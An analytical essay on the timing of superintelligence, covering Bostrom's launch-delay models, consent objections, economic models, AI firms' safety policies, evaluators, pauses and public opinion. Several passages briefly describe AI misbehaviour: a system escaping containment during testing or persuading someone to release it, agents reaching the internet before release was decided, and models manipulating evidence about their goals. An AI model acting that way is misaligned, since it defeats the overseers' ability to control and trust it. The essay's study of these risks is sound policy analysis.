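*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) collects other recent estimates. Evan Hubinger, the alignment lead at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris sees perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI will have made normal life impossible within a year, though his estimate includes wars and other collateral damage as well as extinction.

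Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has called 10% over 20 years a reasonable estimate of the risk to give governments, but has also said he personally thinks it is above 50%. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control was 5%. Some critics reject the whole discussion. Wennerberg quotes the writer Paris Marx, who calls such scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products seem more powerful than they are.

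These numbers measure different things. To decide when to launch, people need to estimate the chance that a launch at a particular time would kill everyone. If someone expects a 10% chance of extinction from AI within a decade, but only a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence in that time, they are treating a launch as 20% likely to cause extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares think a launch with present methods would almost certainly cause it.

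### Bostrom's simplest calculation

Bostrom limits the question in two ways. First, his paper takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which he defines as counting only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the "impersonal" perspective, which includes everyone who might ever live, for future work. Second, he considers only what he calls mundane matters, such as death, illness and the quality of life. He sets aside more "arcane" matters, such as whether we live in a simulation, whether digital minds have moral status, and how superintelligences might trade with each other or with aliens. He thinks these are important too, but leaves them out because they are harder to analyse.

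On these terms, doing without superintelligence is far from safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. He then supposes that a successful superintelligence could stop ageing, so that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

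(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97.1%. If success would raise remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the limits rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

In the launch example, never launching scores 40 out of 100. If the scale measured years of life, with 1,400 years scoring 100, it would score about 3. Most of the difference between a cautious person's table and Bostrom's is in the row for never launching.

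The calculation depends heavily on ending ageing, which nobody has done in humans. It also treats immediate death as the worst possible result. If a failed launch instead led to 1,400 years of misery, as bad as the good years would be good, launching would be worthwhile only if the risk of failure were below about 49%. Bostrom notes that the calculation could also err in the other direction, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

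### How long to wait for safety

A patient can postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it, but might die in the meantime. Bostrom models the timing of a launch in the same way. Safety research removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk each year, while people keep dying at a rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year. After a successful launch the rate falls to m₁, or 1/1,400. Expected remaining life is longest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

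(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where r = −ln(1 − g)

If the risk is already lower than this, they should launch at once. With g at 10%, launching becomes the better choice when the risk falls to 18.6%. If the risk is 20%, another year of research would reduce it by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of the people alive now would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the gain and loss from waiting are almost equal.

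If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. About a fifth of those alive now would die during the wait, but average remaining life would rise from 700 years to about 910. The table, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows the best delay for other cases.

| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
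| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The best delay before building superintelligence is short when the risk falls quickly, because the work of reducing it is soon done, and can also be short when the risk falls very slowly, because waiting achieves so little. The longest delays are best when the risk is very high and falls slowly but steadily.

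The assumed death rate makes these delays too short. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.76% of the world's population each year, less than a third of the 2.5% in the model. People can have 40 years left on average and still face a low risk of dying soon, because most deaths come in old age. With a death rate of 0.76%, launching becomes the better choice only when the risk has fallen to about 6%. If we also account for the ageing of people now alive and keep g at 10%, the best delay is about nine years instead of eight months for an initial risk of 20%, and more than 15 years for an initial risk of 50%.

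The best time also differs from person to person. By the same formula, someone with five years left to live should want to launch when the risk has fallen to 65%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is 13%. Bostrom argues that the best time to launch is earlier if policymakers give extra weight to the worst off, who include many of the old, the sick and the poor. He thinks the opposing view, that people who have reached about 70 have already had a full life, confuses old age with the poor health that usually comes with it.

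### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications in turn. He first discounts future years by 3% a year. He then assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and finally that each extra year adds less value than the one before. The table shows the results when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. The last column gives the risk that people would still accept at launch.

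| Version | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 18.6% |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 15.1% |
| And life twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 24.7% |
| And diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 20.6% |

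Discounting has a greater effect than this table suggests. At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never therefore falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes only 1% of it each year, discounting changes the best course from launching now to waiting 29 years.

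The prospect of a better life after launch strengthens the case for launching early, but only up to a point, because people want to survive to enjoy it. With 3% discounting and 10% annual safety progress, launching immediately is never best if the risk is above about 34%, however good life afterwards would be.

Bostrom represents the diminishing value of extra years with a number γ, which is 0 for someone who values every year equally and higher for someone more cautious. He uses 0.26, based on studies of how people value length of life, and finds that caution does not change his overall results much. But someone with a γ of 0.26 would accept a risk of immediate death of up to 40% to double their remaining life, which most people would probably refuse. Someone who would accept at most about 7% for the same gain has a γ of 0.9. Without discounting, the highest risk that person should accept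 for 1,400 years is 30%, compared with 93% for someone with a γ of 0.26. The conclusion that caution matters little therefore holds only for people who are not very cautious. A risk-weighted rule like Buchak's would lower the acceptable risk further.

### Reaching capability fast, then pausing

In the model so far, someone could launch superintelligence today, and safety work always proceeds at the same pace. Bostrom's more detailed version has two phases. In the first, AI general enough to deploy does not yet exist, so researchers have to study weaker systems. In the second, developers have the system but have not released it, so researchers can test it directly and use it to help with their work.

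Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest at the start of the second phase. In one scenario, research reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. Risk falls by nearly half in those 16 months, compared with about 13% over the same length of time in the first phase, when the rate is 10% a year.

Suppose the first phase of this scenario lasts five years. If the initial risk is 20%, the best pause before deployment is about four months. If it is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, after which the remaining risk is about 15%. Bostrom finds that decision-makers should often shorten the first phase if they can. With an initial risk of 20%, they should reach the second phase immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is because time spent studying the actual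 system reduces risk more than time spent preparing for it.

The death rate could change during the pause. If AI nearly ready for deployment doubled the death rate by helping terrorists or causing wars, the best pause would be shorter. If medicine had already slowed ageing, far fewer people would die during the wait. In the scenario above, with an initial risk of 50%, ending deaths from ageing at the start of the second phase would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.1. Some readers objected that Bostrom gives no probability for a breakthrough against ageing, although it could save many of the same lives as superintelligence. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that it has been slow.

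Tests let people adjust the length of the pause. Bostrom supposes that the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests are weak, since a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80%, but they can still identify the worst systems. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, where the second phase begins at once, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because developers can launch sooner when results are good. As with any option to wait, testing helps only if the results can change the decision.

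The plan also assumes that developers can contain a superintelligence until they choose to launch it. If the system could escape during testing, or persuade someone to release it, the danger would begin in the second phase, and reaching that phase sooner would bring the danger sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which places the danger at building. The OpenAI agents that reached the internet in 2026 did so before anyone had decided to release them.

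Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less careful countries or, if the rules exempt national security, to the military. Computers and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. He therefore prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he notes that any such lead is now only a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses his model favours.

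### Objections about consent and what people want

Häggström argues that Bostrom's model considers people's well-being in place of their wishes. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life, and he regards launching superintelligence anyway as a kind of paternalism. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

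Bostrom does not discuss consent in the paper. When another reader made a similar complaint, he replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but the comparison with surgery has an important flaw. A patient who accepts an operation risks only their own life, and one who declines does not prevent others from having it, whereas nobody can refuse the risks of a superintelligence that others launch.

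Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom in his models can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent in the models to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. One reader argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the certain killing, because about 250 million survivors could rebuild civilisation. Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, so the gamble must be even worse.

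Bostrom gave three replies. First, the simplest model shows only that launching raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. Second, killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance. Third, the two cases differ in fairness, because the trade would leave a few people with enormously long lives and everyone else dead. The difference in fairness is real. The second reply is weaker, because the model concerns a deliberate decision to launch. The objection also applies to the more realistic models, in which people often launch while the risk is still around 20%. The equivalent trade would kill about 1.6 billion people.

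Existing people may also want humanity to continue after they die. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader said that practically any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive could otherwise live happily. The reader also doubted any method by which earlier generations should have gambled everything on a small chance of immortality. Another reader answered that birth rates are falling, and that people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when researchers asked them plainly.

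Bostrom accepted that people have such wishes and said he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He argued that it still describes governments better than the impersonal view, since they spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. The reader pointed out that caring less about the future is very different from not caring at all.

Even a limited concern for humanity's future greatly lowers the highest acceptable risk from launching superintelligence. Suppose a person values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 more years of their own life, and expects humanity to survive if nobody launches. Their highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 49%. If they value humanity's survival ten times as much, the limit is 9%.

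Häggström also worries that policymakers will ignore the paper's restrictions and treat it as advice to hurry. Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence, without adding that it is appropriate only if we leave out everyone not yet born.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom's earlier work supports nearly the opposite view. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that if all future people count, it is worth delaying technological progress by more than 10 million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. If civilisation could last a billion years, a 10-million-year delay would lose only 1% of that time. In his 2026 basic model, with a risk of 20%, the same cut is worth a delay of only about six months.

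In the newer model, waiting is harmful because individuals die. From the impersonal perspective, other people will replace them, so the main danger of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is h a year, superintelligence would remove it, and safety work cuts the risk from launching by a fraction r each year, then humanity is most likely to survive if people launch when the risk from launching has fallen to h/(h + r). This is almost the same formula as before, with the death of humanity in place of individual deaths. If h is 0.1% and r is 10%, they should wait until the risk from launching is below 1%.

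| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk | Best delay for people now alive (basic model) | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | None | 79 years |
| 1% | 50% | None | 170 years |
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 20% | 2.6 years | 7.1 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |

The choice of whose interests to count therefore matters most when safety work is slow. If half the risk disappears each year, the best delay is less than a decade from either perspective. The longest delays in the table are the least reliable, because they depend on researchers making progress for generations and on the pause never leading to war or tyranny.

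The size of other dangers matters too. The forum essay *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues that delay reduces total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with other dangers. This leaves out the rate of safety progress. Even a very high risk from AI is no reason to wait if waiting does not reduce it.

The charity evaluator GiveWell published an older model based on a survey of conference participants. The participants' median estimate was a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, including 5 points from AI. If the other 14 points are spread evenly from 2015 to 2100, getting safe AI ten years earlier would avoid about 1.6 points of risk. Speeding up would then be worthwhile if it raised the risk from AI by less than about a third. If the risk from AI is 20%, as some researchers now believe, an increase of less than a tenth would cancel the benefit.

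### Economic growth and the risk of extinction

Economists have analysed the problem in terms of income rather than length of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers a planner who must decide how long to run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

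A simplified example shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 points, and that AI would make everyone 100 times richer but might first kill them all. If every doubling of income adds half a point, a year of life becomes worth about 9.3 points, so people should accept a risk of up to 36%. Now suppose the first doubling adds half a point, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Then no income can add more than 1 point in total, so the highest acceptable risk is 14%.

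This limit does not apply to longer lives, which give people more years to enjoy the same income. If AI also doubled the length of life, the highest acceptable risk in the second case would rise from 14% to 57%. Jones likewise finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI reduces mortality, which agrees with Bostrom's result that the case for a large gamble depends mainly on longer life. Someone who expects AI to bring wealth but no great medical advances should accept much less risk.

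Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), study a technology that spreads through the economy sector by sector while society learns how harmful it is. They find that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Private firms will tend to move too fast because they do not bear all the damage. Gradual adoption is good advice for harms that appear in one sector before they reach the others, but it is less useful for a superintelligence that could cause a global catastrophe the first time it fails.

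### Where the two sides part

Bostrom and the supporters of a ban disagree less about values than their conclusions suggest. Even on Bostrom's simplest calculation, someone who is 99% sure that a launch today would kill everyone should not launch today. In his basic model, they should wait about 16 years if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, about 35 years if it removes 1%, and forever if it removes nothing. With 3% discounting, the wait when safety work removes 1% a year is 97 years, close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want.

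For someone who puts the risk at 20%, the best delay depends much more on values. At 10% annual progress, it is eight months if only people now alive count and 29 years if the survival of humanity is what matters. Correcting the death rate raises the eight months to about nine years. A cautious person who counts only people now alive may therefore still have good reason to support a delay of about a decade.

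The rate of safety progress is the hardest of these assumptions to check. Researchers can count the tests a model passes or the flaws they have fixed, but nobody knows how to convert such counts into a percentage reduction in the risk of extinction. In Bostrom's basic model, with an initial risk of 80%, raising this rate from zero to 10% a year changes the answer from launching at once to waiting almost 14 years.

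## Who is deciding about advanced AI, and by what tests?

At the end of 2026, nobody is responsible for choosing when to launch superintelligence, although Bostrom's models assume that somebody is. Several companies are building steadily more capable AI, and each makes a long series of smaller decisions about when to start a training run, when to sell a new model and whether to let it work on its successor. Each decision can look routine, but together they may determine whether and when superintelligence arrives. If so, the whole industry would be drifting, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense.

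### One decision or many small steps?

A single training run usually fails the tests for a critical choice. Companies carry out such runs often, and they can withdraw a model that behaves badly unless they have already let people download it. A better candidate is the decision to let AI systems improve themselves without human help. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Dario Amodei, who places this at the far end of a spectrum and calls it full recursive self-improvement. An AI system would build its successor, which would build the next, without any human intervention or understanding. At the other end is mundane work, such as writing code to filter data, for which Anthropic and its competitors have used AI for years. Amodei thinks full recursive self-improvement may soon be possible and would be dangerous for any company to carry out.

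No natural boundary separates the two ends, so a company could reach the far end without ever deciding to. Suppose it takes six generations of models to get there, and each carries a 3% risk of catastrophe. A board that approves any step with a risk below 5% will approve all six, accepting a total risk of about 17% without having voted on it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster, because developers can change the odds by training and testing their systems carefully. This is a good reason to examine each step, but Amodei treats the question of whether to halt as nearly closed, calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the people running the company would judge whether that condition had been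 met.

### Capability thresholds

Anthropic set a firmer condition in its first safety policy, in 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This test capped the risk from Anthropic's own models and used a trigger like those in flood planning.

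Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it has made some commitments to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. It argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development.

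Anthropic's criterion is now closer to expected value, with rivals' behaviour treated as one of the uncertainties. This reasoning is valid for a company whose rivals really would carry on regardless, but each of those rivals can reason the same way. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it gave up its old promise in advance. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a forum post by someone who pushed for the change, predicts that some readers will regret losing the idea of "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens. It also points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, so the promise may never have bound the company very tightly.

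One of the thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will consider it crossed in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- Progress is twice as fast as the quickest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

Beyond this point, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that its models do not have dangerous goals, while allowing for the possibility that the models have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and publish reports that an outside expert has reviewed.

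OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) requires the company to "halt further development" if a model reaches the "Critical" level before the company has specified adequate safeguards. One sign of that level is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A threefold acceleration could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that the company says so publicly, stays stricter than the competitor and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

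Both companies therefore depend on arguments about safety, and it is hard to tell how much risk those arguments leave. The main case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, consists of eight claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely". Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The second claim matters only if the first is false, so the argument has layers, like the one for the Large Hadron Collider. But two directors could accept the whole report and still differ tenfold about the danger. If one takes the two phrases to mean 5% and 60%, that director would see a 2% chance that such a model exists and nothing mitigates the harm. If the other takes them to mean 1% and 80%, the chance would be 0.2%.

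### Outside evaluators

In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. In October, the company gave such access to six staff of the nonprofit METR. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

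Evaluators check the facts that any decision criterion needs, but they do not supply the criterion. They may also notice a flaw that insiders missed, as two outsiders did with the collider at Brookhaven. Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. METR can embarrass a company by publishing its findings, but it cannot fine the company or stop a training run.

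Governments have so far asked for little more. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Basu (2026) describes the accord as formalising self-regulation in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei, who signed it, called it only a start. The US government may be readier to intervene than the accord suggests, since it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

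In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were "unacceptable". This would bring back a cap on risk and give an official the power to enforce it, but the law would still have to define "unacceptable". Lifland supports the power but expects disputes over how risky a model is, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei's further conditions that states remain free to pass stricter laws and that a company that obeys the law remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

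### Waits of days and weeks

Anthropic announced several delays of its own on 30 November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. It also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against model theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei's proposed law would require all leading developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days,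 and an agency could extend the wait.

These measures are chosen for their option value, so they help only if developers act on what they learn. A wait that ends after 14 days whatever the tests show only gives researchers two more weeks. The power to extend the legal wait therefore matters more than its initial length.

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The longer waits would have a larger effect because they would apply to every new model. The table combines Lifland's median forecasts with the superintelligence forecasts in Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

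| Wait before a new model works on AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both forecasts come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't independently confirm each other.

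Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is a fair measure of what Anthropic is giving up, but not of how much safer anyone becomes. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, a delay of 126 days lowers a 20% risk to 19.3%. Amodei hopes that pacing will provide an extra year or two, and argues that this could greatly reduce the danger. At the same rate, two years would lower the risk only to about 16%. For a large reduction, safety research would have to go much faster, as in Bostrom's scenario where researchers test a finished system. Lifland does not believe it will, expects the work to take many years, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

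Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the new measures slow the car to about 85, but that the driver should stop. The comparison assumes that a stationary car is safe, which Amodei would dispute because other drivers are on the road. Still, it shows that slowing slightly helps only if someone is using the time to find the edge.

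### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that audits and assessments are fixed costs. A $10 million audit is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but would ruin one with $5 million.

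Sacks's charge has some force against audits that apply to everyone. It is weaker against the proposed wait, which would apply only to developers whose models are significantly more capable than earlier ones, and so would burden the leading developers most. Lawmakers could exempt small developers from the audits too, as Anthropic's own policy recommends. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, since people can download them and remove their safeguards. Exempting small developers to answer Sacks would therefore leave some of that risk in place.

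On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each limit, which would put the burden of proof on them, as stricter versions of the precautionary principle do. VandeHei and Allen point out that 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws.

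### Does the decision-maker understand the decision?

Somebody has to read the documents that all these tests produce and decide what to do. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Stephen Barrett and colleagues propose a way to check whether that person understands enough to decide. They worry that companies now work so fast, and use AI to write so much of their safety documentation, that a persuasive report no longer shows that any human understands the argument.

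Their method has two parts. The first is a written case that the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. Its writers set out the evidence, check whether the argument is coherent and compare it with outsiders' views. They also list the simplifications the argument relies on and judge whether each is "true enough" for the purpose.

The second part is a personal statement by the decision-maker, who has to show a grasp of four things: the argument for safety, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering at all. For each, the decision-maker must be able to do five things:

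- trace the reasoning
- explain it in their own words
- predict what would change if an assumption changed
- challenge it
- say what would make them revise it

One suggested exercise is to give them a plausible AI-written argument with a logical flaw and see whether they find it.

Nobody can master every detail, so the statement includes a list of what the person does not understand. A director may not know how a test works, which is harmless if only the result matters. If the decision depends on something the director does not understand, the director has to learn it, give reasons for trusting someone else's judgement, or treat the lack of understanding as a reason not to decide.

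Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two cases. In one, a fictional robot manufacturer considers using an AI system to write its software. The other is the proposed treaty on superintelligence, based on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They found they could apply the method to both, though they didn't give anyone the tests of personal understanding they devised. In the robot manufacturer's case, people can measure the system. The evidence on superintelligence is mostly theoretical, so the work is to check how well each step of the theory connects to known facts. They add that it may be useful in itself to learn that we can't understand a very advanced AI.

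Applying the method to the treaty raises two difficulties. First, a president who cannot judge the theory must defer to experts, who disagree so widely about the risk that it is hard to justify trusting one over the rest. Second, a robot manufacturer that follows the advice not to decide keeps its old way of writing software, whereas a president who follows it lets development continue, which has the same effect as refusing to sign. The method is better for identifying decision-makers who have not understood the question than for guiding those who have. It would still be worth knowing whether the people who approve the next training run could pass its test of understanding.

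### Consent to an imposed risk

Even a well-informed decision-maker may have no right to make the decision alone, because other people bear the risk too. Requiring everyone's consent would in effect ban superintelligence, but it would also ban cars and power stations. Sven Ove Hansson suggests a weaker requirement. Everyone has a right not to have risks imposed on them, but that right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system that works to their advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but most people gain from a society with cars.

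By this standard, building superintelligence could be acceptable without everyone's consent, but only on terms that nobody has yet offered. A farmer in Malawi faces the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in California, but has no assurance of receiving the medicine or income that is supposed to justify the risk.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a broader case for democratic control in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the study of existential risk is dominated by a small, unrepresentative group, many of whose members share unusual views about technology and the value of future people. Those views influence which dangers the group studies and which solutions it takes seriously. Cremer and Kemp wanted a much wider range of people to help define the risks and to decide what to do about them, including whether to stop developing a dangerous technology.

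Those who would leave decisions about AI to experts can reply that most voters know little about it, that future generations have no vote, and that democracies built the first nuclear weapons. These are good reasons not to settle technical questions by ballot, but they don't show that experts should settle questions of value. For example, the best delay in Bostrom's models depends heavily on whether only people now alive count, and expertise in machine learning can't settle that. Specialists could estimate the risks, while legislatures or assemblies of randomly chosen citizens decide how much risk is acceptable and for whose sake.

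### Who has asked for a say

In July 2026, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that has gathered 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not ask it to slow anything yet. They want society to have the option to buy time, and write that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories know the technology well, and many have a financial interest in its success, which makes their request more credible. But they chose to join the companies building it, so they are not a representative sample of the people at risk.

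The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, had gone further in October 2025. Its statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. The first condition puts the burden of proof on developers, and the second requires a form of collective consent. The statement does not define how much agreement either condition needs, and a government could use that vagueness to justify lifting the ban or keeping it forever.

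In November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to halt development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that they rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. Unlike evaluators and open letters, a court can compel a company to stop. But a judge applying consumer law has no obvious way to decide how much existential risk is acceptable. Executives may also stop giving public warnings if those warnings become evidence in lawsuits.

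Polls suggest that most Americans want more caution, though the answers depend on the question. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with its statement, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines two positions, and the question left out what people might lose by waiting. Gallup included a tradeoff in its question in spring 2025, when it surveyed more than 3,000 American adults. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible. People can support such rules without wanting a ban, so the Gallup result doesn't show support for the prohibition.

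Both polls predate the incidents of summer 2026, and opinion may have changed since. They also covered only the United States, which has about 4% of the people who would bear the risk.
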